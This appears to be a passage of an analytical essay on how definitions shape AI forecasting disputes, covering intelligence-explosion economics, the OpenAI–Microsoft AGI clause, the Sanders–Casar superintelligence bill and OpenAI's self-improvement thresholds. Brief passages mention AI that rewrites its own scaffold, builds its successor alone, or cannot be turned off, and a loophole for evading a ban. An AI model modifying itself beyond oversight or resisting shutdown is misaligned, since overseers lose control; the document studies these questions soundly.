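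Clear questions don't guarantee good forecasts, but they let people find out they were wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

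### Two rival forecasts and eleven agreements

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes a rapid takeoff. That month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement.

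Five of the points are about what will happen:

- Before "strong AGI", AI will be a normal technology.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future.
- AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at simple chores, such as booking a flight, in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

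The rest are mostly about policy. Both sides think that nobody has solved alignment and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They want developers to be more open and governments to understand the industry better. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" says that people have meant different things by "strong AGI", which has caused "substantial confusion". It defines the term, roughly, as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. This removes one possible verbal dispute. Someone who says that AI is a normal technology, meaning today's systems, doesn't contradict someone who says that it isn't, meaning strong AGI.

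But some of the agreement also follows from the definition. It's hard to see how a machine that outdoes the best people at nearly everything could arrive within a few years and leave life normal. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because they don't expect such a machine that soon, and they say their view would have failed if one did arrive by then.

Both sides agree that strong AGI will come "probably not before 2029", but this wording also covers very different forecasts. The three authors from the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, so they agree "only barely". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

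They also disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work, whether AI that automates AI research would soon reach superintelligence or get stuck on obstacles outside the laboratory, and whether people could control strong AGI without first solving alignment. None of these disagreements depends on what "AGI" means. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any kind of AGI is a property of a system together with its environment. They draw a factual conclusion from this seemingly verbal point, that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory without a long period of feedback from the world.

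One of the authors' shared forecasts was that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Its terms may already need defining, because AI has since proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Whether the forecast has failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human direction "independently" allows.

### What a direct test would need

The surveys varied the wording, but Grace and colleagues didn't report how respondents interpreted it. Rosenberg and colleagues fixed a definition at the start, so they couldn't measure how far apart the groups would have been without it. The joint article was written by people looking for common ground. It gives previous forecasts for strong AGI only from the *AI 2027* side and attributes the change since then to events and a better forecasting model, so it doesn't show what difference the shared definition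 made. These projects suggest that wording can shift a forecast by decades and that large disagreements remain even when terms are carefully defined, but they don't show what share of the disagreement is verbal.

A study that could show this would begin with particular people who already disagree, since the verdict can differ from pair to pair. It would ask for a forecast with the disputed word left undefined, and then for forecasts under each of the meanings people give it. With invented numbers, the median dates might look like this:

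| When will AI be able to do this? | Optimists | Sceptics | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | 2030 | 2050 | 20 |
| Every office job | 2030 | 2036 | 6 |
| Every office job and every manual job | 2044 | 2050 | 6 |

Here the optimists had been using the narrower meaning and the sceptics the wider one. That difference in meaning accounts for 14 of the 20 years between their dates, and the other six are a real disagreement. If the gap between the groups were different under each definition, there would be no single answer, and the researchers would have to report both. Researchers could also use the same table to detect a merely verbal agreement, in which the groups give the same date for "AGI" but different dates for everything else.

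The researchers would have to randomly assign half of each group to the undefined question and half to the defined one, since people who have just said 2030 may stick to it. They would also need a third version that rephrases a question without changing its meaning. Reversing the question doubled the predicted wait in the AI Impacts survey, and an effect that large could easily hide a six-year gap.

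People can interpret the words in a definition differently, so participants should also sort some borderline cases, such as a machine that can do a plumber's work in a new building but not in an old one. If the two groups sort the cases differently, they still don't share a meaning, however careful the definition is.

Finally, the study should show people any of their answers that seem to conflict and ask them to explain. Someone who gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation might say they hadn't noticed the connection, and change one of the dates. Someone else might keep both and argue that a surgeon's job involves more than the tasks anyone could list, which would be a claim about surgery that other people could dispute.

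## What do people still disagree about when the terms are fixed?

Suppose that AI did all the software research at a lab whose stock of chips never grew. Would each doubling of software efficiency come sooner than the one before? Efficiency doubles when the lab can train an equally capable model with half as much computation. This question can be asked without the words "recursive", "self" or "slow". If the answer is yes, the lab would have a *software intelligence explosion*, one that comes from better software alone.

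In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask nearly the same question: could AI progress keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips? They decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its different definitions had caused so much confusion, as two of them explained in a note for METR (2026). People who accept their version of the question still give very different answers.

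### A model with two parameters

The economist Charles Jones published the usual model in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to software, the model has the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, A, proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort.

The parameter λ measures the return to more effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

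R depends on hiring when people do the research, but it also depends on the software when AI does it. If doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β).

Take β = 1 and λ = 1.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. With λ = 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and the next takes about 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

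| λ, with β = 1 | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so some physical limit would have to stop them. Progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1, a threshold much like the one at 1 for Yudkowsky's k. This can happen even when λ is below 1, as long as β is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last.

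Growth is smooth in every row, and even the explosive case takes almost six years to produce a thousandfold gain. A takeoff within months would need a much shorter first doubling or a much larger gap between λ and β.

### Why the sign of λ − β is an empirical matter

Good's argument doesn't establish the value of β, which measures how much harder each improvement will be to find than the last. People have to estimate both parameters from the history of research.

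There is a convenient way to estimate their ratio. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the ideas getting harder. In that case λ/β equals the number of times efficiency doubled in a year, divided by the number of times effort doubled. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has tripled every year, since staff and chips at the leading labs have each grown about that fast. They also collect estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and the ratio depends heavily on which one is right:

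| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | λ/β if effort triples |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, because "software" can mean only the initial training or also everything that follows it. But the last two rows cover the same thing and still differ by almost a factor of three.

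Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), think the data are too weak to show whether the ratio is above or below 1. Earlier estimates for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models gave substantial probability to ratios above 1, but their error ranges extend well below it. The measures of research effort are also poor. Counting papers in a field misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting a lab's staff and chips misses what it learned from other people's research.

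### The argument for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that if AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, software progress could plausibly keep getting faster, even with no new hardware.

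Davidson and Tom Houlden, two of the people most associated with the idea of a software explosion, then estimated how large the effect would be. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so the total amount of thinking increases 900-fold. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They considered it unlikely, at about 20%, that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

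A shortage of chips could limit what 900 times as much thinking achieves, because AI researchers test ideas by training models and more thinkers would compete for the same machines. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If that continues, the same chips can run more experiments after every improvement.

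### Can thinking replace chips?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have both written for Epoch AI, doubt that software progress could accelerate for long on its own. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an Epoch essay arguing that if experiments and insight each need the other, acceleration can last only until the lab runs short of computing power.

Economists often describe such a case with a formula for combining two inputs. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of thinking, with both starting at 1 and weighted equally. Research output is then (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ expresses how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Even unlimited AI researchers would then speed up progress only about thirtyfold.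 If ρ is −0.5, the ceiling is 4, and if ρ is 0 or more, there is no ceiling.

The Epoch essay conceded that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". Capping the speedup at 30-fold is hardly reassuring, because a year's progress would then take 12 days. Progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find, but a lot could happen before then.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis the two replaced each other easily, but hardly at all when they allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

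This second result bears on Eth and Davidson's answer. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so a lab can run more experiments on models like last year's. But if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments about as large as the lab's biggest training run, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run only the same few experiments a year, however good its software gets. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

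A related worry is that efficiency gains have been larger for large models than for small ones, as some recent research found. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used in training and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 does nothing until the lab has more chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have ever larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had a reason to look for other methods.

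### Data and other weak links

Much of what people count as better software may be better training data. Filtering out bad text probably helps only once, but AI might be able to produce an ever larger supply of good practice problems. If it can't, a lab could run short of data even with enough chips.

Jones, whose 1995 model both sides use, made a more general argument in 2026 about what he calls *weak links*. He expects automating intelligence to speed up economic growth, but thinks the slowest remaining tasks will hold growth back until AI has taken over the vast majority of them. Amdahl's law describes the same limit inside a lab. If training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, making one of them 100 times as efficient doesn't quite double the lab's overall efficiency, and further gains in that stage add almost nothing.

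Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, especially parts whose results are easy to check. They therefore think growth spurts are likely, with doubling times getting shorter for a while and then longer again. During a spurt, both sides could point to accurate measurements. That is one reason to ask how many doublings an explosion would last, as well as whether one would start.

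### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close the present feedback is to sustaining itself. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, the feedback sustains itself only if those points double research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

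To estimate what a point adds now, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with a model that scores 16 points higher. Tests in 2025 hadn't clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, thinks the feedback is much further from the threshold than Cunningham's group does, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies. The gap between him and the group is smaller than it seems, because the group considers the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were 1.3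 to 1.6 times, the group's other assumptions would give Naam's range. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Neither estimate covers a lab where AI does all the research. People still do part of it, which limits how much a better model can add. The feedback could strengthen abruptly when AI takes over the last of their tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think it is already strengthening, and METR's note says its authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

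OpenAI's November report is the most detailed account of how much of the work people still do. EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35% between March and October on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, in addition to the rise to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Writing that code matters a great deal in the two-parameter model, because more efficient code would let the same chips run more AI researchers.

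These figures are good evidence that AI is getting closer to doing all the research, though it still has far to go. If a project needed five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently 46% of the time, agents would finish only about 2% of such projects without help. The figures are much weaker evidence about λ and β, because agents could complete every task and still find each doubling harder than the last.

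They also show how output changed, but not how cost changed. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This may be a sign that agents have become far more valuable, but it also means that research effort has been growing faster than before. If improvements in software efficiency haven't sped up to match, the return on effort is falling.

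### Feedback beyond one lab

A person can reject a software explosion and still expect an intelligence explosion. In the 2026 paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek show how, by treating research as a network of fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software discoveries by 0.6% and chip discoveries by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip discoveries by 0.6% and software discoveries by 0.5%. With chips fixed, software can't sustain its own acceleration, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each field speed up by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so the two fields together accelerate.

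Money adds another feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more and its owners can spend the earnings on chips and data. Davidson and his co-authors conclude that growth becomes explosive if all these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the point to rival labs. If they share their improvements, the field can sustain its own acceleration even when no single lab could. Hanson had something similar in mind in 2008.

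Factories take years to build, so this wider feedback would probably be slower than software feedback. It would also be harder to hide. Which of the two comes first would therefore affect how much warning a government gets.

### Erdil and Patel in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil thought there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel had written that he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

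The ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates their disagreement because the dates are for different events. AI could match every expert some years before it takes over all the work. Patel's date for AI researchers is also compatible with Erdil's 20%. If λ is below β, or if chips are the main constraint, a lab could have AI as good as its best researchers in 2028 without an explosion before 2029. They do seem to disagree about how soon AI will match human experts, but we would need Erdil's date for that event to know by how much.

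Some other forecasts also differ in what they predict. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that some AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Clark was forecasting the start of full automation, while the study's participants were forecasting an acceleration, so a person could accept all three numbers.

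AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. That progress is strong evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work, but mathematicians don't need a large cluster of chips to test each idea, and a proof checker can immediately verify whether a proof is correct. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at this kind of work. We should therefore expect rapid progress in mathematics whether Patel's view or a more sceptical one is right. Progress at designing new kinds of AI would be better evidence for choosing between them, because experiments there take a lot of computing power and success is harder to recognise.

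### Which observations would favour each side?

Faster AI progress wouldn't be enough by itself to establish that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when labs turned to models trained to reason at length. AI agents were doing little research then, so the new training method is a better explanation than feedback. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. There is no sign of runaway feedback in that trend so far, particularly as labs have kept adding chips and staff.

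More useful observations would hold the chips fixed or at least account for them:

| What to observe | Result that favours an explosion | Result that favours the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| A team gets more AI researchers but no more chips for experiments | It makes much faster progress | It spends the extra time waiting for experiments |
| AI finds improvements by testing small models | Most of them also work on the largest models | Most of them stop helping as models grow |
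| A lab adopts a model one index point better | Research effort rises by more than 15% | The rise stays near 9% or below |
| Labs use far more AI in research | Software efficiency doubles in less and less time | Doublings take as long as before, despite the extra effort |

The threshold in the third row assumes that λ/β is 1, so it would move if a better measurement gave a different ratio. A result in the first row could also change over time, since a team might go faster for a month and then run out of ideas that are easy to test.

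Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. Labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive with human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The argument from scarce chips would look much weaker if managers said that doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both. If they said it would hardly help, a shortage of computing power would also hold back a lab with many AI researchers.

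## When does the choice of words itself matter?

Economists who find "recursive self-improvement" confusing can write an equation instead, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but a judge has to apply the words that are in a law or contract. Chalmers therefore counts some verbal disputes as important. Whether something is "murder" or "marriage" may be a verbal question, but the answer can change people's lives. He also cites the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Even if the two men agreed about everything they had said, whether it counted as an "argument" would still determine whether the customer got what he paid for.

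Words also matter because of their associations. If people start calling an act "torture" or "terrorism", they may see it very differently without learning anything new about it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), for example, mentions that President Donald Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". If his usage caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

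### Arguing over how to use a word

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell introduced the term *metalinguistic negotiation* in 2013 for a dispute about how people should use a word that is conducted as if it were about the facts. One of their examples is an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two sports fans can disagree about this even if they agree about how fast he ran, how he trained and which races he won. A dictionary might not settle the argument, because calling a competitor an athlete is a kind of honour, and the fans disagree about whether a horse should get it.

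In *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, Kocurek gives an example with money at stake. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, and its tax bulletin lists burritos as sandwiches. People who agree about what goes into a burrito can still have good reason to argue about whether it is a sandwich, especially if they are legislators revising the tax.

Nobody in that argument has to be confused. Kocurek contrasts it with a dispute in which one person says that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning a financial bank, and another denies it, thinking of a riverbank. That dispute ends as soon as they notice the misunderstanding. As Cohnitz puts it, "You cannot talk past one another and know it." So if two people discover that they mean different things by "AGI" and keep arguing, they must be arguing about something else, possibly the word itself.

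On Kocurek's account, such people have different *semantic plans*, or decisions about how to use words. Two gods could know everything about Pluto and how English speakers use "planet", and still argue over whether Pluto is a planet, if one planned to follow the astronomers' definition and the other didn't. Chalmers's definition doesn't obviously cover this case, because it traces verbal disputes to a disagreement about what a word means, and the gods agree about what "planet" means in English. Plans can also be incomplete. Someone may have decided that grilled cheese is a sandwich and soup isn't, but not whether a burrito is.

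The usual objection is that people often deny they are arguing about how to use a word. The sports fans would probably say they are arguing about a horse, and the campers who told James they meant plain honest English "round" would have said something similar. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can be wrong about how their own conversations work, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. That is true, but it would let a philosopher apply the diagnosis to anyone, whatever they said. A fairer check is to offer the fans a ruling, such as that horses count as athletes for this list. If that satisfies them, they were probably arguing about the word, but if one of them still insists that a horse can't want to win, they disagree about what horses are like.

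It also matters whether people are still writing the text. Legislators drafting a bill are choosing what its words will cover, so they can reasonably argue for whichever meaning would have the best results. Once two companies have signed a contract, what they meant by a word is mostly a question of fact, and a company that argues for a better meaning is trying to change the deal.

### The AGI clause

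OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft began investing in the company the next year, and its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI could deny Microsoft, its largest investor, the most valuable technology by declaring that a machine met this definition.

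"Most economically valuable work" doesn't specify how to measure work. Suppose a system outperforms people at all office work but no manual work, and office work accounts for 40% of working hours and 60% of wages. The system outperforms people at most work if we count wages, but not if we count hours.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI, which OpenAI would meet when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Accountants can check profits more easily than anyone can check whether a system can do "most economically valuable work", but the two tests can give opposite results. A chatbot that made $100 billion in profit from advertising would pass the financial test even if it couldn't do most jobs. A system that did every job better than people might fail it if competition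 kept the price close to the cost of running the system.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but the meaning of the term was no clearer. Four months later, Chen's group argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. If OpenAI had declared AGI that month, a panel that agreed with them could have ended the revenue sharing, while one that used Hassabis's stricter standard would have let it continue.

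The companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, however advanced its technology becomes, and Microsoft keeps its licence to the models until 2032. These dates largely replace the disputed word. That works well in a contract about money, but it wouldn't help in a law meant to stop a dangerous machine.

### Which systems would the superintelligence ban cover?

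Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their definition of superintelligence changed in between. Their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The bill itself covers AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

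The change from "match or exceed" to "beat" could decide whether a system is legal. A model might be better than people in 40 of 100 listed domains, equal to them in 20 and worse in 40. It would match or exceed people in 60 domains, which is surely a broad range, so the September summary would ban it. The bill's main definition would not ban it, because it would beat people in only 40 domains, which isn't most. But the bill also allows counting tasks instead of domains, and if the 40 domains where the model beats people contained most of the tasks, the bill would ban it. Someone would also have to decide whether "human" performance means a typical person's or an expert's in each field.

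Casar has also defined superintelligence quite differently, in a television appearance excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". A fairly stupid program that had copied itself onto millions of computers might meet this definition, but a system far better than people at everything would not, as long as it shut down when told to.

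Most of the criticism concerns a different part of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six characteristics the bill lists is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading labs are already developing.

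This is a strong argument against the sponsors, but it depends on what "automate" means:

| Reading of the trait | Would it cover the leading labs' AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Automate the whole process, with no people | No |
| Automate some of the work in the process | Yes |
| Greatly accelerate the process, where "greatly" means doubling its speed | Perhaps at Anthropic, since METR's range of estimates includes a doubling |
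| Greatly accelerate the process, where "greatly" means ten times its speed | No |

Reason argues that "automate", unlike "accelerate", has no adverb such as "greatly" to argue about. But a car factory that has automated its packing hasn't automated the process of making cars, so the narrow reading isn't far-fetched. The sponsors' remark about today's models suggests they intend the wide reading. The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a researcher would need to know which reading was right before starting work.

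Another trait Roll Call lists, a system's ability to modify its own functions, is at least as hard to define. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the 2025 research system that rewrote its scaffold, seems to have this ability if a system's functions include those of its scaffold. If they include only what is in the weights, it doesn't, but SEAL might, since it produces notes for its own training. On a very broad reading, the trait would cover any chatbot that saves notes about a user and answers differently the next day. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably doesn't want to ban that chatbot, but he could say so in the bill.

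Since this is still a bill, its sponsors and critics can ask which systems the law should stop and then choose words that cover them, without working out what "automate" really means. Better wording wouldn't satisfy Gary Marcus, though. He supports a federal AI agency and can see arguments for a pause, even one lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a ban that is permanent and applies only in the United States. He could object to that under any definition of superintelligence, so his dispute with the sponsors is substantive.

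Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### "Ban RSI"

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. On 11 November he said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But as Reason notes, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The skinny bill is still a proposal, so its drafters have yet to choose which sense of "self-improvement" to use.

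Their choice would make an enormous difference:

| What the law would ban | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents that help a lab's researchers | An AI that builds its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that edits its own thinking (RSI₁) | Only if the scaffold counts | Legal | Legal |
| AI that builds its successor with no people (RSI₂) | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Any AI that speeds up AI development, as in OpenAI's definition of RSI | Banned | Banned | Banned |

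A ban on RSI₁ would not cover what most people now worry about. The widest ban would cover nearly every AI company, along with a student who asks a chatbot to fix an error in training code. The ban on RSI₂ comes closest to what Casar seems to want, but if it applied only when no people took part, a lab could avoid it by having one employee press "approve" before each step.

Cotra's milestones suggest a way to close this loophole. The legal test could be how much slower the research would go without people, rather than whether people take part. An employee who only presses "approve" would then make no difference, because research would continue at the same speed without them. Congress would still have to choose a limit and find a way to measure the slowdown without asking a lab to dismiss its staff. That would be hard, but legislators would at least be debating their actual disagreement, which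 is how much control people should keep.

"Ban RSI" may still be useful as a slogan because it can unite people who would disagree about the details, including some who haven't considered them. But it can also hide those disagreements. Two members of Congress could both promise to ban RSI even though one wants to prevent AI from replacing human researchers and the other wants to prohibit researchers from using AI. They would discover that their agreement was merely verbal when the bill was drafted.

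### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes abilities that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. One category, "AI self-improvement", has two thresholds.

OpenAI must tighten its security when a model reaches the "High" threshold, which means the model's effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI's agents put in about three workdays for every human one, so someone who counts hours could say that every researcher already has three assistants. But the agents finish fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and few managers would call an engineer with that record highly performant. People on either side can accept all of OpenAI's figures and disagree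 only about how to read the threshold, but that reading determines whether OpenAI must tighten its security.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is for a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two signs is enough. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, so that an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes about four weeks. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for such a model.

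The speed indicator doesn't match the phrase "fully automated". A lab could reach that speed while people still chose every research project, and OpenAI would have to treat the model as recursively self-improving. Conversely, if a lab's researchers all left and its agents kept progress going at the 2024 pace, research there would be fully automated but no faster. Whether the model was Critical would then depend on whether agents only as productive as the people they had replaced counted as "superhuman".

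The mismatch probably helps prevent harm, because very fast progress could be dangerous whoever is in charge. The delay is more worrying. If "several months" means four, a lab improving at this rate would have produced about four new generations of models before it could be sure it had crossed the line. OpenAI would have to rely on the other sign for an earlier warning, and that sign depends on what "superhuman" means.

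A single company could also have reasons to read similar words in opposite ways. OpenAI stood to gain under its old agreement with Microsoft from finding that its systems outperformed people at most valuable work, but under the Sanders-Casar bill it would have to argue that they don't outperform people in most domains. Under its own framework, OpenAI both writes the definition and decides whether a model meets it.

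### Replacing the word with a number

One way to avoid these arguments is to define the disputed term by a measurement. The Sanders-Casar bill does this for its temporary pause, which Stan reports would apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. People can count operations without agreeing about what makes a system advanced. But the threshold will correspond to different capabilities over time. If training efficiency triples each year, a lab could match a 10²⁵-operation model after two years with only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the limit.

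LawAI, a law and AI think tank, considers such thresholds an excellent first filter but recommends combining them with tests of what a model can do. In comments on a draft report about AI policy in California, it advised legislators to choose definitions that track risk and are hard to circumvent. A proposal from OpenAI soon had problems with both criteria.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from Jakub Pachocki, and it doesn't require a definition of "superintelligence".

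Suppose a model predicts three successive words in a sentence and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is their geometric mean. The perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, or 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

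Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures for perplexity and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, got much better at programming while its weights, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. A lab that had reached the limit could use this training to make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text.

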